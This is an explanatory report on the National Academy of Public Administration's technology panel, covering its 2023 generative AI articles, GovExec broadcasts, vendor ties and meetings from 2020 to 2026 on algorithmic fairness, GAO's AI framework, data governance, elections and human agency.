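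*AI and Government Communications* (Mechling, 2023) recommended personalised AI conversations with the public, along with investment in transparency and alliances with companies and other governments. Mechling also advised moving from discussion to small tests before any large commitment. He overstated the growth in computing power, writing that computers became a million times more powerful by 2010 and "another 33 million times by 2020". The 33 million is the gain since 1970, and the gain in the 2010s alone would be 32-fold.

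In the last article, *Making AI Better Than Us* (2024), Shark argued that AI learns human prejudices from human data, and that engineers who try to correct them may not agree on what is fair. He recommended more diverse data, tests for bias and continued monitoring. The disagreement over fairness is a real obstacle, but some of the article's technical background is wrong. He wrote that one version of ChatGPT "was trained on 175 billion parameters", but parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, not its training data. He also wrote that generative AI learns from people at every moment, whereas developers normally train a model before they release it. In a note at the end, he acknowledged using generative AI to develop "certain materials".

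### What the panel promised and what appeared

The Call to Action announced seven topics. Six received at least partial treatment:

| Topic promised in May 2023 | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Services to citizens | Article, September 2023 |
| Decision-making | Pardo and Bray, December 2023 |
| Ethics and AI governance | In part, through Bonnell on trust and Shark on bias |
| Government communications | Mechling, October 2023 |
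| Chatbots, comments and rulemaking | Chenok and Huth, October 2023 |
| Cybersecurity | Stempfley, October 2023 |
| Elections | No article; a webinar in June 2024 and a broadcast scheduled for March 2025 |

The panel added articles on the workforce, education and the redesign of governance, and a general introduction by Mechling in July. The clearest gap is the missing article on elections, because the 2024 presidential campaign was about to begin.

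The publishers disagree about the length of the series. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Generative AI in Public Education* (2023) describes itself as one of eight articles, and the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Jerry Mechling* page calls the communications article the eighth. The IBM Center's numbering leaves out the articles on trust and cybersecurity, and its copy of the rulemaking article, by Chenok and Huth (2023), gives the second and fourth articles the same title. The panel's own list, kept by the Academy, has eleven pieces from May 2023 to March 2024 but omits the one on redesigning governance. Together the two lists contain twelve pieces, including the Call to Action.

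### The GovExec broadcasts

Panel members also arranged the partnership with GovExec that produced the online series *AI in the Public Sector*. The first season had eight episodes, released between 23 October and 18 December 2023. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, most of the speakers were its Fellows. GovExec's page for the series also lists ACT-IAC, a nonprofit that brings government and the technology industry together, as a partner.

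The season closely followed the articles, and several episode descriptions reuse their wording. But the episode on decision-making was narrower than Pardo and Bray's article and looked at federal purchasing, which GovExec put at more than $500 billion a year. The Academy also released two of the episodes on its podcast, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Internal Operations of Government* and *Generative AI in Government Communications*.

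The second season, from March to May 2024, moved from general advice to what governments were doing. GovExec scheduled sessions on state and local governments, the Defense and Commerce departments, the General Services Administration and the National Science Foundation. The federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, was due to discuss President Biden's executive order on AI. A third season ran from February to June 2025. GovExec's *AI in the Public Sector* schedule for that season lists election security, government purchasing and AI under the Trump administration. In July, the National Academy of Public Administration released an interview from the season with Representative Don Beyer of Virginia as a podcast, *U.S. Rep. Don Beyer (D-Va) visits AI in the Public Sector* (2025).

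The first season won an Award of Distinction from the Communicator Awards, in a category for public service and activism campaigns. The award recognises communications work, so it is little evidence of whether agencies took the advice. The Academy called the series "highly successful" but published no audience figures with that claim.

### Reach and independence

Through GovExec and the IBM Center, the panel could reach working officials who do not visit the Academy's website. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication for local government, also published Shark's workforce article. Publication in these outlets does not show how many people read or watched the material.

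The arrangement brought the panel close to companies that sell AI to governments. Chenok signed the Call to Action, co-wrote the rulemaking article and runs the IBM Center, which published much of the series. He had earlier led public-sector technology consulting at IBM, according to his GovExec biography. IBM's *Putting citizens at the center of government services with AI* promotes the company's assistant, which removed the need for a New Jersey agency to answer an average of 6,200 calls a month. IBM has also been a platinum sponsor of an event held by ACT-IAC, GovExec's other partner on the series. Stempfley works for Dell, which also sells technology.

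These ties probably affected which questions the series covered. Most of the articles discuss how government should use AI, and few discuss when it should refuse to. The 2020 agenda had called for a moratorium on facial recognition, but none of the three demands in 2023 was for government to stop using anything. The ties do not make the advice itself wrong, and the human review that Chenok and Huth insist on would, if anything, slow a sale.

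### How the advice compares with federal practice

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. That April, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies to adopt AI faster but set minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Pardo and Bray had also stressed testing and human responsibility, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had done so four months before the Call to Action, in its January 2023 risk framework. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the panel influenced the rules.

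Fraud detection is one area where Pardo and Bray's comparison is still needed. RealClearPolicy's *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System* (2026), an opinion article, supports using AI against fraud in federal benefits, which the administration has set up a task force under Vice President Vance to address. The article claims that AI can tell good providers from bad ones faster and more consistently than any human audit team. Consistency is a weak test, because a system that flagged every clinic with many wheelchair claims would be perfectly consistent even if some of them were honest. An agency could give the same closed cases to auditors working without AI and to auditors using it, then count the frauds each group missed and the honest providers it accused.

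Governments have also begun to use AI on existing rules, as Chenok and Huth suggested. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, used an AI tool to look for federal regulations to repeal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* describes a discussion that July of how AI was already streamlining regulations and how to preserve human input. Virginia's head of regulatory management was among the speakers. Chenok and Huth saw old rules as a cautious place to start. That holds only while the software's output is advice, because repealing a rule when the software has misread the law leaves the people it protected no safer than a bad new rule written by AI would.

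Shark was right that workforce training was urgent. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) cites an October 2023 survey in which mayors reported that only 2% of cities were using AI, and a September 2024 survey in which more than half of senior government workers said they regularly used it. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing them cannot measure growth. The Roosevelt Institute suggests that they reflect both rapid adoption and a gap between official use and employees' own use. If so, many officials learned to use AI before their employers had decided how they should use it.

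Companies are paying for some of the training. Google Cloud says Google's charitable arm is funding a $15 million programme to teach AI skills to US government workers through two outside organisations, the Partnership for Public Service and InnovateUS. Hendler had warned in 2021 about relying on vendors to explain AI. A vendor-funded course can still be good, but an agency should check that it also teaches staff when to reject the vendor's product.

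## Meetings on fairness, data and human agency, 2020 to 2026

The panel has held more than twenty meetings since late 2020, most of which appear in the Academy's *Standing Panel* calendar. The December 2020 session on fairness has the fullest written account. For most of the others, the written record is an announcement listing the speakers and the questions they planned to discuss.

### Can AI make government decisions fairer?

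On 18 December 2020, the technology and social equity panels met to discuss a working paper from the Princeton Project in Computational Law. Shark moderated with Gary Glickman, who then chaired the social equity panel, according to the Academy's announcement. Joseph Avery, one of the paper's four authors, presented it. The Academy's *Joint Panel Session between the Standing Panel on Social Equity in Governance* (2020) summarises the discussion. The organisers started from a 2019 finding that training does little to reduce implicit bias, prejudice that people act on without noticing. They wanted to know whether software could do better.

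The researchers studied one decision that prosecutors make: whether to reduce a criminal charge. They built three models:

- A predictive model estimated how the office would have treated the defendant in the past.
- A "race-neutral" model applied demographic parity, which means that each racial group gets reductions at the same rate.
- The last model estimated how the office would have treated the same defendant if she had been white.

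The researchers tried the models on the case of a young Black woman arrested for a theft of less than $300. This would normally be a misdemeanour, but her record raised it to a felony. The predictive and race-neutral models gave a low likelihood of a reduction. The last model rated a reduction nearly certain, so they recommended one.

San Francisco's district attorney had announced a different approach in 2019, which was to hide race from prosecutors when they decide some charges. This stops prosecutors from reacting to race, but unlike Avery's last model, it cannot show whether the office treated people differently in the past. However, Avery's model changes only the woman's race and keeps her criminal record, so it misses any bias in how she got that record. It also assumes that the office treated white defendants correctly, when the office could equally achieve fairness by being stricter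 with them. If the office had seen few white defendants with a record like hers, the near-certainty might depend on a handful of cases.

The researchers wanted prosecutors to use the models first in training, where they would write down how they make a decision, compare it with the model's answer and discuss whether the person or the model should change. This is the most convincing use, because nobody's liberty depends on the model's answer. Before using the models in real cases, an office would need to publish its data and code as far as privacy law allows, and let defendants contest wrong information and present mitigating facts. It would probably also need legal advice, since US courts allow governments to treat people differently by race only in narrow circumstances.

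The researchers' advice on explanation is weaker. They thought an office should first build a model that works, then find a way to explain it before using it on real cases. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand from the start. Rudin's approach is safer here because a defendant needs to know the model's real reason for a result to challenge it.

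In the discussion, one speaker pointed out that most local governments outside the 100 or so largest could not build such a system and would buy one off the shelf. Others asked who would own the data and whether a town could rely on a model that the vendor kept secret. Avery suggested a contract clause requiring the vendor to have an independent party validate the model. The town should choose that party, because a vendor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

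### What GAO's framework asks of an agency

In June 2021, GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI that addressed some of these questions. The panel invited two GAO officials, Taka Ariga and Stephen Sanford, to discuss it on 21 October. According to the Academy's *Presentation from the GAO on AI Framework* (2021), they planned to cover how designers can avoid building in flaws and stay in control of their systems.

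GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 practices under four principles. Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for its auditors, including the types of evidence to collect. The imaginary county that used AI to award help with heating bills shows what this would involve:

| Principle | What GAO asks an agency to do | What an auditor might request from the county |
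|---|---|---|
| Governance (9 practices) | Set clear goals, assign responsibility, involve a range of people, manage risks, follow the law and let outsiders see how the system works | The name of the official who can switch the system off |
| Data (8) | Document where the data came from; check its reliability, bias and security, and the choice of variables | Proof that the credit file lists the right people at each address |
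| Performance (9) | Define precise measures, test each component and the whole system, look for bias and plan human supervision | Error rates for English and Spanish applications |
| Monitoring (5) | Keep checking results, set limits on drift, record corrections and decide whether to keep or expand the system | Monthly error rates, and what staff did when they rose |

"Drift" means that the data or the model's behaviour changes over time, often because the world has changed. Suppose fuel prices double and many working families apply for help for the first time. The county's system has data on few applications like theirs, so it starts to reject eligible families. The county will catch the problem if it checks a sample of rejections every month and investigates when more than 5% are wrong, but not if it tested the system only once, before launch.

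The framework's main strength is that it turns general principles into evidence that others can check. Participants in GAO's expert forum also wanted agencies to give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code. That would help a town with a secretive vendor, but only if the town's contract gave it access.

GAO leaves the agency to set the hardest numbers, including how much drift to accept. The framework is also harder to apply to a language model that an agency rents from a company, because the agency may be unable to document the training data and the company may change the model after the agency tests it. GAO still points agencies to the framework when it discusses generative AI on its *Artificial Intelligence* topic page.

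### Sharing data between governments

The panel's work on data governance began with problems older than generative AI. On 20 May 2022, it held a joint session with the intergovernmental systems panel about why governments struggle to combine their data. Shark organised it with Pardo, then the technology panel's vice-chair, and Shelley Metzenbaum and Mark Pisano of the other panel.

The Academy's *Joint Intergovernmental Systems and Technology Leadership Standing Panel* (2022) gives the COVID and opioid epidemics as examples. To track overdoses, for instance, a state may need ambulance records from counties, death records from medical examiners and treatment records from insurers. If a county counts overdoses where they happen and the state counts them where the victims live, their totals will differ even if every record is correct.

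The organisers thought culture and incentives, as well as technology, were obstacles. This is plausible, because a county that pays staff to clean its records may see most of the benefit go to the state. The organisers planned to ask each speaker to describe the problem and a vision for solving it, name the three biggest barriers and the three most important actions, and explain who should act and what would motivate them. The session was also meant to prepare for a future Academy project on the subject.

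The panel next applied the same concern to the climate. In October 2022, it held a session on how cities use technology to respond to extreme heat. Two more followed in 2023. The first, on 10 August, covered global data from earth observation, which scientists use to model climate change (the Academy's *Solving the Data Problem for the Climate Crisis Part 1* (2023)). The second, on 14 September, covered the local data that communities need to reduce emissions and prepare for damage, according to the Academy's *Solving the Data Problem for the Climate Crisis Part 2*.

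The division was sensible because a satellite can show that a region is getting hotter, but a mayor choosing where to open a cooling centre also needs to know which flats have no air conditioning. The organisers planned to discuss what data AI would need to help with either task. AI can estimate some of the missing data, but no one can check its estimates without a survey of the flats.

By 9 October 2024, the panel was asking how to make data "AI-ready". The Academy's *Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2024) lists four speakers: Oliver Wise, the Commerce Department's chief data officer; Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer; Mary Conway Vaughan of Johns Hopkins University; and Joel Gurin, president of the Center for Open Data Enterprise. They were due to discuss public data, unpublished government data and private data, as well as the risks of using generative AI to apply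 these data more widely.

For example, a clerk filling in a table of household sizes might enter "99" when the size is unknown. A person who knows the table will ignore those entries, but an AI system that hasn't been told what the code means could count them as households of 99 people. An agency therefore has to publish the meaning of its codes along with the numbers.

### The dispute over federal data

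Gurin moderated the panel's most political session, on 21 May 2025. In the Academy's *Ensuring the Future of Federal Data* (2025), the organisers wrote that federal data collections were "under attack from the Trump administration". They said that agencies had removed thousands of web pages and datasets after the president's directives on diversity, equity and inclusion, climate change and "gender ideology". They also warned that this or a future administration might alter or end other collections.

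The announcement does not include the administration's reasons, which President Trump gave in executive orders on 20 January 2025. He told agencies to remove messages that promoted "gender ideology", and presented this as a way to defend women's rights and use accurate language about sex. He described federal DEI programmes as wasteful and illegal discrimination. In his order on energy, he blamed ideologically motivated regulation for high energy costs but did not tell agencies to delete climate data.

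These reasons could justify removing a page that promotes a policy, but they are weak reasons to remove measurements. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, took down pages about its national survey of teenagers' health, and a federal judge ordered their return that February. Supporters and opponents of Trump's gender policy both need figures like these to argue about its effects. The organisers were therefore right that the removals threatened useful data, but "under attack" is also a claim about motive.

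A podcast rebroadcast of the session lists Gurin and three other speakers: Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist; Steven Pierson of the American Statistical Association; and Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Ross has since become a Fellow, as the Federation of American Scientists announced. None of the listed speakers represented the administration. According to the Academy's note after the event, they discussed advocacy, lawsuits, legislation, monitoring and new sources of data.

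Dozens of organisations had already saved copies of deleted data, but archives can't replace data that agencies stop collecting. If an agency drops a question from a yearly survey in 2025, there will be no answers for 2026 to save. Monitoring at least lets researchers learn of such changes while there is still time to object. A month earlier, the Academy's executive organisation panel had invited Nick Hart of the Data Foundation to present an encrypted channel for reporting changes to federal data. The announcement for that meeting, the Academy's *Standing Panel on Executive Organization & Management* (2025), referred more neutrally to "renewed scrutiny and disruption".

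### Elections and the leadership of AI

The panel held its session on election technology with the Academy's Elections Working Group on 12 June 2024, five months before the presidential election. Shark moderated a discussion among four speakers. The Academy's *Elections, Technology & Trust* (2024) reports that they discussed misinformation, staff training, security and public trust. Small and rural jurisdictions may have the most trouble, because they can lack money, staff, broadband and public confidence. The written summary advises officials to be as transparent as possible and to use help from the federal Election Assistance Commission, state governments and reputable nonpartisan groups.

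The advice is sound but general, and it does not distinguish between, for example, an electronic list of voters and a machine that counts ballots, which can fail in different ways. Transparency also works best when people can check something for themselves. A public hand count of a sample of paper ballots lets voters test the machine's result, whereas with a vendor's published security certificate they have to trust the vendor.

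On 9 July 2024, the panel met to discuss who should lead AI governance. Pardo was due to moderate a discussion with David Bray; Doug Robinson, who represents state chief information officers; Jason Snyder, the chief information officer of Massachusetts; and Kellee Franklin, an adviser on preparing staff for AI. The Academy's *AI Governance* (2024) lists three questions for them: whether government needs "guardrails" or looser "guiderails" would be enough, how rules written today can stay relevant as generative AI changes, and which senior executives should be responsible.

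OMB had partly answered the last question for federal agencies in March 2024, when it told them to appoint chief AI officers and told the largest agencies to set up governance boards led by their deputy heads. States and cities had more freedom to decide. It makes sense for the chief information officer, who knows the systems, to answer for whether they work as specified, and for the head of the programme to answer for decisions about people. The head of a benefits office, for example, knows how a wrong rejection affects a family.

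### The human agency paradox

In spring 2026, the Academy published three essays by Bray, a Fellow who runs the consulting firm LeadDoAdapt Ventures. He begins *The Human Agency Paradox*, published on 20 April, with the claim that technology has given Americans many more options while millions of them feel less in control of their lives. He gives five causes:

- People face too many options, and algorithms they do not understand choose which ones they see.
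- Organisations know a great deal about individuals, who know little about how organisations use their data.
- Automated systems replace human judgement and leave people no way to reach a person.
- AI makes decisions that even its developers cannot fully explain.
- Organisations measure efficiency but not whether people can get what they need.

A city that issues disabled parking permits at one counter might add a website, an app, a chatbot and an automated telephone line, then close the counter when most people stop using it. Residents would have four ways to apply instead of one, but all four would send the application to the same software. If the software rejected a man because his surname was spelled differently on his medical form, he could no longer go to the clerk, who would have corrected the problem in a minute.

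The example supports Bray's argument about automation but also shows that the paradox combines two problems. The man suffers because the city took away the one option that worked, not because he has too many. The evidence that having many options paralyses people is mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were much less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 than from a display of six. Ten years later, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero.

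Bray also cites no survey to support the claim that millions of people feel less in control. Even if they do, technology may not be the cause, since rent, illness and insecure work also limit people's choices. And the online application helps a woman who cannot leave her home. The paradox is better read as a warning about what can happen when governments automate a service than as a general law.

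His remedies mostly address the stronger half of the argument. In *From Principles to Practice* (2026), published a week later, he proposes that cities let AI flag applications for permits and benefits but leave the final decision to trained staff. States would guarantee a "right to analog", so anyone could deal with government without the internet or AI. They would also set up review boards to ask whether a system increases people's agency, is transparent, lets them challenge mistakes and keeps an offline option. These questions, like Bray's 2023 proposal for review boards, leave out error rates by group.

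The right to analog would have saved the man's permit, but Bray does not discuss its cost. If a counter costs $300,000 a year, each visit costs $10 when 30,000 people use it and $100 when only 3,000 still do. A city could reduce the cost by having one counter handle permits, benefits and taxes, though its staff would need the authority and training to correct mistakes in all three.

An employee with two minutes to review each file will tend to accept the software's recommendation, so the city needs to measure how often staff find and correct the software's mistakes. Bray partly justifies human review by arguing that "true artificial intelligence remains elusive". Accountability is a better reason, because it will still apply if AI becomes more accurate than the staff.

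He wants agencies to give measures of empowerment as much weight as efficiency, and suggests asking whether people feel in control and whether they can appeal effectively. The second question is more useful, because a friendly chatbot could make people feel in control without correcting any decisions. An agency should therefore also measure how long it takes people to reach a human and how many wrong decisions it reverses.

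The last essay, *Leading Positive Change* (4 May 2026), is about how to get such changes adopted. Bray advises people inside organisations to build a reputation for good work, find allies in other departments, start with small pilots and listen to those who object. He also argues that leaders should give people protection, a way to contribute and a sense of purpose. The practical advice is reasonable, but he gives no example of an agency that followed it and gave people more control.

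The panel planned a one-hour discussion of the paradox for 21 May. The Academy's *Advancing Trust and Human Agency in AI-Era Governance* (2026) lists Shark as moderator. The listed speakers include Bray, Robinson, Patricia Cogswell of the consulting firm Guidehouse, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University and Sharron McPherson of Resilience Technologies. The three main themes all come from Bray's second essay: collaboration between people and AI, the design of choices and separate rules for different technologies.

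### Security and the October 2026 essays

The panel also held sessions on cybersecurity for senior managers in March 2022, on replacing old government systems in March 2025 and on state and local cybersecurity in September 2025. Another session covered the chips inside government equipment. In the Academy's notice, the organisers warned of counterfeit and tampered chips and called for independent tests that can find them quickly without destroying the device. Bray, Bobbie Stempfley, Angela Brescia and David Mussington were due to speak. The organisers also planned a report on how governments could write such tests into their purchasing rules and share them with allies.

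Two Academy essays from October 2026 refer readers to an earlier meeting of the panel. The Academy's news page lists them without naming the authors or the meeting. The 14 October essay begins with a "collision" involving "exponential technology". The 21 October essay opens under the heading "When Paperwork Replaces Physical Reality", which would fit the session on chips because a supplier's certificate can be in order even when the chip is fake.
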